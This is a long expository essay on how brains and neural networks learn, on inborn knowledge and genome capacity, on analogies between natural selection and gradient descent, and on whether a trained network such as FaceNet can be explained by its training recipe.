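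The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images from an agent moving around inside it, and trained image networks on them without labels. Networks trained with five objectives scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent at telling the two objects apart, where chance was 50 per cent. Another network, in which each block of layers learned from its own local error and no error signal passed between blocks, performed as well as the chicks.

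A single object on a screen still gave the chick many different views. The object completed a full movement every six seconds, or about 100,000 in a week, and a chick that walks around sees each one from slightly different positions. Sampling these views more densely improved the best network up to about 20,000 images, as direct fit would predict.

Pandey and colleagues also measured how much the architecture contributed before any learning. An untrained 10-layer network scored 60.1 per cent, and an untrained 34-layer one scored 76.1 per cent. Training raised the smaller network's score to 88.9 per cent but added only about 4 points to the larger one's. Built-in structure and learning can partly substitute for each other, so we can't tell from a good final score how much each contributed.

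The chicks had a harder task in one respect, because they received no labelled examples. To score a network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled pictures of both objects from 11 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. When they trained the classifier on only one range, it did worse but still beat chance.

Some of the training objectives also contained human knowledge. The best-performing one trained the network to treat blurred or recoloured copies of a picture as the same picture, so engineers had in effect specified which changes don't matter. Networks that used time as a teaching signal relied less on such help, and their successes and failures across viewpoints resembled the chicks'. The study makes it plausible that chicks learn to recognise objects this way, though it can't establish that they do. It also leaves out imprinting, the instinct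 that made the test possible, which leads chicks to try to stay near the first conspicuous object they see.

### The evidence for inborn knowledge

Spelke has argued that object perception depends on inborn systems. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old babies a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the rod to be whole and were surprised by the gap.

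By four months, however, a baby has spent many hundreds of hours looking at things. In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns a similar test, and the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Other researchers later found that newborns can pass the test with a different kind of motion, so the earlier failure may reflect poor eyesight rather than missing knowledge.

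The evidence on number is stronger. In 2009, Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played newborns sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds, and the babies looked longer at displays with the matching number of shapes. They were a few days old at most, so they had had little time to learn to match sounds with shapes by number. This ability is crude and doesn't resemble arithmetic, but Spelke claims only that later learning has such systems to build on.

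In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued more broadly that most animal behaviour comes from wiring shaped by evolution, and that learning mainly adjusts this wiring. Spiders hunt soon after hatching, and a foal can stand within hours of birth, so neither has time to learn from many examples. The argument is convincing for spiders, but much less so for reading or chess. It also requires an explanation of how an animal's genes could specify so much wiring.

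### Sixteen thousand synapses per bit

Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits. Lillicrap and Kording stress that the usable amount is much smaller, because DNA is highly repetitive, mostly doesn't code for proteins, and acts through only about 20,000 genes, many of which have nothing to do with the brain.

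Set against over 100 trillion synapses, even the maximum is tiny:

100,000,000,000,000 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 16,700 synapses per bit

One bit can record whether a synapse is strong or weak. The human genome would have to be over 16,000 times larger to store that bit for every synapse in the brain. A complete list of which neurons the synapses connect would fill about 600,000 genomes, because identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits.

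Not every animal has a genome too small to specify all its neural connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying one neuron out of 302 takes just over 8 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, so it could in principle specify every connection.

A human genome can't do that, but it can contain rules for growing connections, and a short rule can determine many of them. If an image has 10,000 points and the next layer has 10,000 units, connecting every point to every unit requires 100 million separate weights. A convolutional network connects each unit to only the nine nearest points and uses the same nine weights everywhere. At 32 bits per weight, the nine weights take up 288 bits, and the rule takes a few more. Together they give the network a strong bias towards local patterns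 that can appear anywhere. Rules like this let the 34-layer network in the chick study score 76.1 per cent before training, when its weights were random.

Short rules can also produce useful weights. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues trained a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. This compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the larger networks sometimes performed almost as well before any learning as fully trained ones. The tasks were far simpler than those people face, but the experiment shows that a small genome can encode a skill without listing every connection.

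The genome's limited capacity doesn't rule out an inborn grammar. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult stores about 1.5 megabytes of information about their language, nearly all of it about words. Their best guess for syntax was only about 700 bits. Even if that is far too low, the genome has ample room for some rules about phrases. It doesn't have room for everything else an adult knows, and Lillicrap and Kording point out that some of this knowledge, such as what balloons are, is unlikely to be inborn.

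The amount of information in the speech a child hears is also small compared with the number of synapses. Fifty million words, at a generous 10 bits each, carry half a billion bits, or one bit for every 200,000 synapses. If most synapses need particular values, the information must come largely from the other senses and from the brain's own activity. Some of that activity begins before birth, when waves of firing cross the retina and help organise the visual pathways. By producing such activity, the genome can supply training data as well as wiring.

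### What a general algorithm must be given

The no free lunch theorem makes some bias unavoidable, but the chick study suggests that the architecture and objective can be quite general for object recognition. An architecture that detects local patterns and an objective that links one moment to the next can account for much of this ability, provided that the animal moves around and keeps looking.

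Much of the inborn knowledge may lie in that last condition. Mark Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that newborns less than an hour old turn their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. This preference needs only a crude template, but it ensures that a general learner sees thousands of faces up close, so detailed knowledge of faces need not be inborn.

Grammar seems to need something that current networks lack. Children learn to form complex questions from about 50 million words, but current networks fail at this with a similar amount of text. They could need a bias towards phrase structure, as Chomsky thinks, but they could instead need a better general architecture or the sights, gestures and intonation that transcripts omit. If the bias is specific to language, it could lie in the starting weights. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths trained a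 network on many small artificial languages, after which it could learn new languages of the same kind from a few examples by ordinary gradient descent.

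## The comparison with natural selection

Evolution supplied whatever a newborn brain starts with, including its ways of learning. Hasson and colleagues think learning also works much as evolution does. Natural selection produced wings without a theory of aerodynamics, and on their account a network learns to recognise faces without a theory of faces. They use the comparison to argue that psychologists could accept a short explanation of how minds learn, just as biologists accept a short explanation of how species arise even though every species is enormously complicated.

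### Five parallels

Hasson and colleagues match five parts of evolution with five parts of learning:

| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| Variation: organisms produce more offspring than can survive, and the offspring differ | Dense sampling: the learner meets many varied examples |
| Inheritance: genes preserve past adaptations, and mutation adjusts them | Plasticity: synapses preserve past learning, and experience adjusts them |
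| Genetic code: combinations of genes can produce very many kinds of organism | Neural code: combinations of connection strengths can produce very many kinds of behaviour |
| Selection: the environment weeds out poorly adapted variants | Objectives: prediction error or reward determines which changes the learner makes |
| Generations: the process repeats over billions of years | Samples: the process repeats over a lifetime of perceptions and actions |

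The first row pairs varied offspring with varied training examples, but offspring are alternative solutions to the problem of surviving, whereas training examples are part of the problem the network has to solve. The counterpart of varied offspring would be a set of networks with different weights, and the counterpart of varied examples would be the range of winters, predators and diseases that a species encounters.

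The parallel between natural selection and training objectives is more informative, because each determines what its process fits. Hasson and colleagues note that one could divide face photographs in countless ways, such as by eyelash length, but that only a few divisions are useful to an animal. They add that an organism may die outside the environment its species adapted to, much as their sine-wave network failed outside its training range.

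### The arithmetic of selection

Let p be one type's share of a population, w the average number of offspring that its members leave, and w̄ the average for the whole population. In the next generation, the type's share is

p′ = pw/w̄

Suppose a new variant makes up 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. If w is 1.1 for the variant and 1 for the others, w̄ is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001. The variant's share rises to 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 1.1 per cent. The ratio of variant to ordinary organisms grows by 10 per cent in every generation, from 1 to 99 at the start to about 139 to 1 after 100 generations, when the variant makes up 99.3 per cent of the population.

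Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form. Here p is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, w is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and w̄ is the average of w over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If a hypothesis starts at 1 per cent, and each of 100 independent observations is 1.1 times as probable under it as under its only rival, its probability also ends at 99.3 per cent. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* builds on this equivalence to treat the evolution of complex organisms as a kind of inference.

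Both calculations only redistribute shares among existing candidates. A variant that starts at zero stays at zero, however useful it would be, and so does a hypothesis that nobody has considered. Evolution gets new candidates from mutation, but Bayes' rule includes no way to generate new hypotheses.

For traits that vary by degree, biologists use an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979. It looks much like gradient descent:

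Δz̄ = Gβ

Δθ = −η∇L

| Lande's equation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|
| z̄: the average traits of a population | θ: the weights of one network |
| β: how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait | −∇L: how steeply the loss falls with each weight |
| G: how much the traits vary by inheritance, separately and together | η: the step size |

The main difference is between G and η. In a hypothetical bird population, beak length and beak depth each have an inherited variance of 2 mm², and their covariance is 1 mm² because birds with longer beaks tend to have deeper ones. Each extra millimetre of length raises relative fitness by 0.1, while depth has no effect. In one generation, average length rises by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 mm, and average depth rises by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 mm. Gradient descent with a step size of 2 would change length by the same amount but leave depth unchanged. If all the birds had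 inherited the same beak length, selection could not change it.

Lande's equation also applies to the variant that started at 1 per cent. Its share is the average of a trait that equals 1 in individuals with the variant and 0 in all others. The variance of this trait is p(1 − p), or 0.0099, and the slope of relative fitness is 0.1 ÷ 1.001. Their product is a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, as before. When the variant reaches half the population, the variance is 0.25, and its share rises by 2.4 points in a generation. Selection therefore speeds up when variation increases and slows down when it decreases, without anyone adjusting a step size.

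Frank (2025) argues in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that Lande's equation is closer to Newton's method, which finds the best value of a quantity by dividing the slope by the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. In the one-weight network, the slope was −24 at the start and the curvature is 8, so Newton's method moves the weight by 24 ÷ 8 = 3 and reaches the right answer in one step, whereas gradient descent approached it gradually.

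With many weights, the curvature is a table of numbers, and its inverse multiplies the slope as G multiplies β. But Newton's method calculates the table from the shape of the error, while G depends on a population's ancestry and mutations. Strong selection also tends to use up the variation it acts on, so G may allow little change in the direction that would help most.

Frank fits these methods and many others into one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is usually a slope, M rescales it, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. He derives the formula from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into the part due to some members becoming more common and the part due to the members themselves changing. Because the Price equation is true by definition, Frank presents his formula as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis.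 The formula helps show how two processes differ, for instance in what sets M, but it can't count as evidence that brains learn by anything like natural selection.

### What evolution can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made a more restrictive comparison by asking what could evolve in a reasonable time. In his 2009 model, described in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), an organism is a rule that gives one of two responses to each situation. Mutation randomly produces slightly different rules, and selection acts on how well each rule performs.

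Vitaly Feldman proved that whatever can evolve in this model can also be learned from a certain kind of limited feedback, and vice versa. The learner proposes a rule and finds out only how well it agrees with the correct responses on average, without seeing any individual example. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states the two theorems.

Learning only from average performance is a serious limitation. Suppose there are 20 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the right response depends on whether an odd number of three particular switches are on. A rule of the same kind that uses two of those switches and one wrong one is right exactly half the time, the same as a rule that uses three wrong ones, so average performance doesn't show that the first rule is closer. A learner that could examine individual cases would need only a few dozen to work out which switches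 matter. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) therefore describes learning from statistics alone as weaker than Valiant's standard model of learning from examples.

Evolution may still be more capable than this suggests. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found a large class of evolutionary procedures that work within Valiant's model, where researchers had known only a few. But the theorems concern what some evolutionary procedure could achieve, and they don't show that real genomes mutate the way such a procedure requires.

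Biologists have found a closer resemblance to neural networks in the way organisms develop. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) stress in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that evolution changes the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance themselves. *Intelligent design without a creator?*, a popular account from Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, gives the example of limb length. If an animal's limbs vary independently, becoming taller requires a separate change in each limb, and the uneven stages in between may be harmful. If the connections between its genes make the limbs vary together, a single change can lengthen them all. Past selection can strengthen such connections, much as training strengthens connections in a network, which in Lande's equation would mean that selection alters G.

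Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggest that this kind of learning might explain how populations become better at evolving. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, ask when such learning would prepare a population for conditions it has never met. A pattern of development that captured what past environments had in common might help, but a "quick fix" that works only in those environments would be overfitted to them and wouldn't help.

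Watson's research is a problem for Hasson and colleagues, who use evolution as their model of a process that fits the world without capturing its underlying structure. If evolution sometimes captures that structure, comparing brains to evolution gives less support to the idea that brains don't capture it.

### Where the comparison fails

Gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, whereas mutations occur whether or not they would help. In the one-weight network, half of all small random changes would increase the error. That fraction is the same in larger networks, but random changes become much less efficient as the number of weights grows. In a network with 140 million weights, like FaceNet, even a random change that helps typically reduces the error by less than a ten-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size.

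Random changes can be enough to train small networks. Bartsev (2026), in *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process*, trained tiny networks, some with only six neurons and 36 weights, to respond to one signal in a stream and ignore others. The program made one copy of the network by adding a random amount to each weight and another by subtracting the same amounts. It then kept whichever of the original and the two copies performed best over 100 symbols, and repeated this until the network made no mistakes.

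A population can also follow a slope without any of its members calculating it. If birds with longer beaks leave more offspring, average beak length moves in the direction of β. Frank describes engineering methods that work the same way when nobody can compute a gradient. They test many random variations on a current guess, then move the guess towards the ones that did best. Evolution can therefore have a direction even though mutation is random, but finding that direction takes many trials.

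A second difference is that ordinary training has no reproducing population. It repeatedly changes one set of weights, so there are no rival copies with different numbers of descendants and no inherited variation that could run out. A training run also ends with one network, whereas a population can split into species that survive in quite different ways.

Training also differs from natural selection in its objective. Engineers write down a loss before training, but nobody sets a target for evolution, and biologists often have to estimate fitness by counting descendants. Fitness also depends on what the rest of the population does. When males are rare, parents who have more sons tend to have more grandchildren, so sons become more common until the advantage disappears. Training resembles this when a game-playing program practises against copies of itself, because its opponents improve as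 it does. For most networks, though, the objective is known exactly, which should make it easier to explain a network by its training than an animal by its evolution.

### A process that built a learner

Hasson and colleagues' table presents evolution and learning as two separate fitting processes, but evolution also built the brain that does the learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, emphasises this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When engineers train a network to play the video game Pac-Man, gradient descent produces the finished player. Evolution, by contrast, produced a brain that still had to acquire nearly all its knowledge during its lifetime. Byrnes therefore compares evolution with the engineers, the genome with their code, learning over a lifetime with training, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained player.

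Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares a language model's initial training with evolution, because both slowly compress a huge amount of past experience. He compares learning over a lifetime with what the trained model does with new text while its weights stay fixed.

The amount of information counts against Buckman. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over 400 times as much. Initial training can therefore store many facts that wouldn't fit in the genome and that each person would have to learn. In Buckman's favour, language models learn new tasks from examples in their input. Byrnes accepts that GPT-3 could do some of this, but he argues that it couldn't keep expanding its knowledge without changes to its weights, partly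 because its input had a maximum length.

The choice affects how much a simple learning rule would explain. The brain's learning rule corresponds to the rule that engineers wrote if Byrnes is right, but to a procedure that gradient descent has built into the trained weights if Buckman is right. In the second case, researchers would have to find that procedure in the weights to understand it.

### Selection among patterns of neural activity

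Some researchers propose that natural selection literally operates inside the brain. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, simulated a group of small networks, each of which produced a pattern of activity representing a possible solution to a problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. When one network had a better solution than its neighbour, it trained the neighbour to reproduce its pattern. The copies were imperfect, so some were better than the original, and these spread in turn.

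Czégel and colleagues' model differs from an older theory, neural Darwinism, in which experience strengthens some existing groups of neurons at the expense of others. In their model, the patterns themselves multiply and change over many rounds, so selection can build on earlier improvements. But too much noise destroyed good solutions faster than selection could preserve them. The model shows that such a process could work, but Czégel and colleagues write "if it exists" when they discuss real brains.

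Even if brains work this way, selection wouldn't replace error correction. In the simulation, a network copied its neighbour's pattern by adjusting its output connections to reduce the difference between the two patterns, which is a form of supervised learning. Selection determined which pattern to copy. Selection might be most useful in planning, where a small change to a sequence of actions can ruin it, so there may be no smooth gradient to follow.

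### What natural selection explains

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south one night in late August. Shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold northerly wind set it off. These proximate causes explain how the behaviour works. The ultimate causes explain why it evolved, which is a separate question. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so selection had favoured ancestors that left in time.

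By analogy, a network's circuits explain how it recognises a cat, and its training explains why it has those circuits. The analogy isn't exact, because learning happens within a single lifetime, as development does, and Mayr counted development among the proximate causes. It still suggests that a theory of learning and a description of trained weights can be compatible.

Evolutionary explanations can also be too easy to invent. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists who divided an organism into traits, made up an advantage for each one, and replaced any story that failed with another. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where rounded arches support a dome. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. The birds' deeper beaks are similar.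 Depth increased only because birds inherited it together with length.

Hasson and colleagues cite this criticism against researchers who think that a network uses whatever neat rule they find in its units. It applies equally to the claim that a network has some property because training rewarded it. The property might be a by-product, and someone would have to retrain the network on different data or with a different objective to find out. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, has also drawn on evolution to argue for studying how a network's parts arise during training.

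At its best, evolutionary reasoning makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe Darwin's study of *Angraecum sesquipedale*, a Madagascan orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. Darwin reasoned in 1862 that the orchid's pollinator must be an insect with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. He predicted that Madagascar had such a moth, and naturalists found it more than four decades later.

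Hasson and colleagues rightly say that evolutionary theory can't be used to predict the tree of life a million years from now, or on another planet. But Darwin could predict the tongue length of an unknown moth because he knew in detail the flower it fed from. Researchers can use theories of learning to make similar predictions. Hasson and colleagues use the idea of direct fit to predict that a network trained on about 5,000 faces, roughly as many as a person knows, would recognise faces in a more human-like way than FaceNet does. Testing this doesn't require reading the network's weights. But a successful prediction wouldn't show how the network recognises a face, just as Darwin's prediction didn't show how the moth uncoils its tongue.

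Natural selection also needed a theory of inheritance before it could fully explain evolution. Darwin, like most biologists of his time, thought that offspring blend the traits of their parents. If that were true and organisms mated at random, the variance of a trait would halve in every generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth would be left, and selection would have almost no variation to act on unless new variation kept appearing very fast. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas showed that parents pass on separate units that don't blend, so variation can last. Ronald Fisher and others combined Mendel's genetics with natural selection in the early twentieth century, and Lande's equation builds on their work.

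Even with genetics, knowing what selection favoured often doesn't reveal the mechanism. Bartsev's smallest networks all performed one of the tasks perfectly, but their weights fell into eight clusters and varied within each one. The clusters differed only in the order of two hidden neurons and the signs of their connections, so one basic description of the mechanism fits them all. But knowing that selection had favoured this function would not be enough to identify that mechanism.

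Physiology fills this gap in biology. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects people against severe malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Selection explains why the variant is common where malaria has long been widespread. To explain why patients' blood cells become sickle-shaped, biochemists had to discover that a single altered amino acid makes haemoglobin molecules stick together when oxygen is low. Anyone designing a drug to stop this needs to know about the haemoglobin, even if they understand how the variant evolved.

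## Whether a theory explains if its fitted parameters stay opaque

A single altered amino acid explains much about sickle-cell disease and is easy to describe. A trained network may have no comparable part. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that nobody will find a short account of what a network's weights do. Hasson and colleagues think such an account is unnecessary. Both groups conclude that researchers should explain a mind by how it learns, though for different reasons.

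### The argument from compression

Lillicrap and Kording's argument has four premises:

1. To understand a system in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. A network that performs as well as a person in a complicated domain must hold a great deal of information about that domain.
3. Much of this information can't be compressed, because the world is full of arbitrary details. Balloons come in rubber and foil, for example, and clowns often carry them, but neither fact follows from a general principle.
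4. The training recipe, by contrast, fits into a few pages of code.

So people can understand the recipe but perhaps not the parameters. Lillicrap and Kording say only that the first premise holds "at least so far", and they allow that somebody may one day invent a language for describing trained networks compactly.

They illustrate the argument with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, although players have long tried to write one in instruction books. Any short list would leave out rules that would still improve play a great deal.

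A short program could play Go perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Lillicrap and Kording avoid this problem by asking for a short description that people could use to judge a position immediately, which Go lacks.

Lillicrap and Kording support the third premise by pointing out that engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but can't readily shrink a network that recognises ImageNet pictures below about 100,000 parameters. People can't interpret these smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording also cite the estimate that a speaker's knowledge of their language takes up 1.5 megabytes, which as plain text would fill a book of about 250,000 words.

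But a book of that length isn't opaque. Any reader can look up a word in a dictionary and understand the entry, even though nobody can summarise the whole dictionary without losing most of it. Since so little of the 1.5 megabytes concerns syntax, a speaker's knowledge might consist of a long list of words and a short procedure for using them. Networks are harder to read than dictionaries because they spread each feature of the world over many units and use each unit for many features, as Hasson and colleagues explain. Lillicrap and Kording therefore need a further premise, that there is no compact description of how a network stores and retrieves information. That premise doesn't follow from the world being full of arbitrary details.

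The number of parameters can also make the difficulty seem greater than it is. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) report in *FaceNet* that a version with 7.5 million weights did about as well as the one with 140 million.

Another problem is that the recipe is compact only if one leaves out the data. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that people understand something better if they can work out more about it from the same amount of memorised information. The recipe alone does badly by this measure, because nobody can work out the weights from it without the training data. FaceNet's 140 million weights take up 560 megabytes at 32 bits each. Each training image consists of 220 × 220 × 3 = 145,200 numbers, so 200 million images take up about 29 terabytes at one byte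 per number, over 50,000 times as much as the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording could reply that the recipe doesn't have to include the images themselves. The description "photographs of 8 million people" is enough, because another collection of the same kind would probably produce a network that works about as well. This is a good reply, but a description that fits every network trained on such photographs can't explain how one of them differs from the rest.

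Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain the way physicists describe a gas, giving its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording answer that atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each neuron may be unique and have a memory that goes back to birth. They accept that a simplified model could help to predict eye movements, for instance, but argue that it couldn't do what a brain does in a complicated environment. This is a very demanding standard, because a physiologist can explain the heart as a pump without being able to build one, and an explanation of why a network mistakes one person for another doesn't have to recognise faces itself.

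### The glass-box argument

Critics often call neural networks black boxes, meaning that they give the right outputs without any explanation of their inner workings. Hasson and colleagues reply that they are "glass boxes":

1. Engineers know a network's architecture, objective, update rule and training data, and they can look up every weight.
2. People call the network a black box only because they expect its weights to contain rules that a person could follow.
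3. This expectation is a mistake, because a network can fit the world without learning its rules, as evolution does.

They conclude that the architecture, objective and update rule already provide a concise way to understand networks. They also quote a line from the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This implies that anyone who understands a network could create one. The reverse doesn't follow, because people can create things without understanding them, as they did when they baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

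Schroff and colleagues, who created FaceNet, treated the network as a black box when describing their method and left a better understanding of its errors to future work.

Being able to observe every part of a system may not be enough to understand it, even when a simple account exists. In 2017, Kording and Eric Jonas applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor running early video games. They could observe every transistor, but the methods didn't reveal how the chip processes information, even though engineers already understood it. This counts against the glass-box argument. It also weakens the case for pessimism about trained networks, because failing to find a compact account doesn't show that none exists. But people designed the chip to have a clear organisation, so there may still be no compact account of FaceNet, whose weights nobody designed.

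This debate tends to conflate several kinds of opacity that philosophers distinguish. In 2020, Kathleen Creel described three ways a computer system can be transparent: people can know the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, or what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. FaceNet's engineers knew the training algorithm and the code, and they could in principle have recorded every step of the training run. They could also record every step the finished network took to process a face. But they knew the algorithm the finished network follows only in the form of 140 million weights.

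In 2022, Florian Boge drew a distinction specific to networks that learn, between how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. The glass-box argument doesn't reduce what-opacity, and it doesn't fully remove how-opacity, since someone can know an update rule without knowing where millions of updates will lead. For example, Schroff and colleagues found that training FaceNet on the most confusable faces from the start could make it collapse and give the same output for every face. They avoided this by choosing slightly easier examples.

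### What philosophers ask of an explanation

According to an influential older view, scientists explain something by deducing it from general laws. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of an oar that looks bent in water. Its appearance follows from Snell's law of refraction, which follows from Maxwell's equations. A network's weights follow from the recipe, the data and the random choices made in training, so on this view the recipe and data seem to explain them. The only known way to carry out this deduction is to run the training, which took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers for FaceNet. At the end, the engineers have the weights but still don't know how they work.

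Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that scientists explain by unifying, which means deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. The recipe does well by this standard because researchers can use the same pattern for faces, sentences and board games. In each case, they specify an objective and data, and argue that training should produce a network that does what the objective rewards. Reading the weights of a single network might add little, because the results might apply only to that network.

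James Woodward holds that an explanation must show what would have happened if something had been different. Lillicrap and Kording make the related argument that the recipe is more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change a system. But which is more useful depends on the change. Researchers need to look at the data to find out what would have happened if the training photographs had included more children, but they need to look at the trained network to find out what would happen if one unit were disabled.

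Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that explaining how something works requires describing its mechanism, which means identifying the parts responsible and showing how their organisation produces the result. By this standard, a network's training recipe explains how training works but not how the trained network recognises a face. A complete list of weights doesn't explain that either, because it doesn't show which of them matter.

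David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. One level covers what the system computes and why, another the procedure and representations it uses, and another the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Training a network and using it are separate processes, so each has its own three levels:

| Level | Training FaceNet | Recognising a face |
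|---|---|---|
| What it computes and why | Weights that place photographs of the same person close together | Whether two photographs show the same person |
| Procedure and representations | Gradient descent, with slopes from backpropagation | Turn each photograph into 128 numbers and compare the distance between them with a threshold. How the weights produce useful numbers is unclear |
| Physical parts | A cluster of processors | Any computer that can do about 1.6 billion operations per photograph |

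The recipe and the weights let us fill in all of this table except the central part of the recognition procedure, which is what a psychologist would most want to know about human face recognition.

### Two mistakes, only one of them explained

Hasson and colleagues expect that FaceNet would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. People also have more trouble recognizing faces from races they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect.

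FaceNet's objective suggests why this would happen. The network trains on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Its loss for each set is

loss = d(same) − d(different) + 0.2, or 0 if this is negative

where d is the squared distance between the network's representations of two photographs. If d(same) is 0.5 and d(different) is 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to widen the gap. Once d(different) exceeds d(same) by 0.2, the set has no further effect. If the training data contain no East Asian faces, no set ever includes two different East Asian people, so training never directly pushes them apart. The network can only use the differences that it learned to detect between Western faces.

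Hasson and colleagues didn't test this on FaceNet, but *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019) reports that other networks trained on faces of one race did badly on another. On faces from group A, a network trained on A scored 79.2 per cent and one trained on B scored 28.9 per cent. On faces from group B, a network trained on B scored 84.3 per cent and one trained on A scored 34.3 per cent.

In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks of a standard design on different numbers of photographs of White adults to measure how the effect grows with experience. They scored each network by how often it rated two photographs of the same person as more alike than two photographs of different people, so guessing would score 0.5. Networks trained on fewer than ten photographs scored only 0.016 higher on White faces than on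 Asian ones, which could be chance. For networks trained on at least 10,000 photographs, the gap was 0.175. Training improved performance on both groups, but much more on White faces.

The training objective matters as well as the data. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found the other-race effect in networks trained to recognise individual faces, but not in networks trained to classify objects and detect faces, even when the networks had equal experience with faces. Researchers can discover the effects of both the data and the objective without reading any weights. Lawrence and colleagues describe Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a theory if they can foresee its consequences in general terms without exact calculation. By this test, researchers understand the other-race effect in networks fairly well.

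Now suppose that FaceNet confuses two people, Anna and Beth. On a standard test of 6,000 pairs of photographs, it was right 99.63 per cent of the time, so it made about 22 mistakes. In 13 of these, it failed to match two photographs labelled as the same person, though Schroff and colleagues found that five of those labels were wrong. In the other nine or so, it mistook two different people for the same person, as it does with Anna and Beth.

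In that test, FaceNet usually declared a match when the squared distance was below 1.242. A complete record of its calculations would list over 3 billion operations, ending with a distance of, say, 1.1 between Anna and Beth. The record would be accurate, but it wouldn't show what about the two faces caused the mistaken match. The recipe doesn't show this either, because it is the same for the thousands of pairs that FaceNet judged correctly.

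If people also find Anna and Beth hard to tell apart, their resemblance may be enough to explain the mistake. But networks also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial face-recognition networks. The best were almost perfect on tests designed for people, but they were also the most likely to match two photographs after the researchers had altered one to look like a different sex or race. Still, networks and people tended to find the same pairs difficult, so resemblance probably explains many ordinary errors.

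Experiments like this can partly explain a mistake without anyone looking inside the network. If removing Anna's glasses from her photograph raised the distance above 1.242, the glasses would be part of the reason for the match, which is the kind of answer Woodward asks for. But the experimenter has to guess what to change, and the result wouldn't show how the network combines the glasses with the rest of the picture.

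### What the recipe rules out

Large networks can fit even random labels, so a critic could object that direct fit is compatible with any outcome and therefore explains none.

This is nearly true of the update rule alone, though gradient descent does rule out some things. If every training input to the one-weight network were 0, the gradient 2x(wx − 6) would always be 0, and the weight would never change. The architecture rules out more. A network that outputs wx can't turn 2 into 6 and also 4 into 10, because the first requires a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 2.5. Larger networks rule out much less, so most of what such a theory can predict comes from combining the recipe with particular data.

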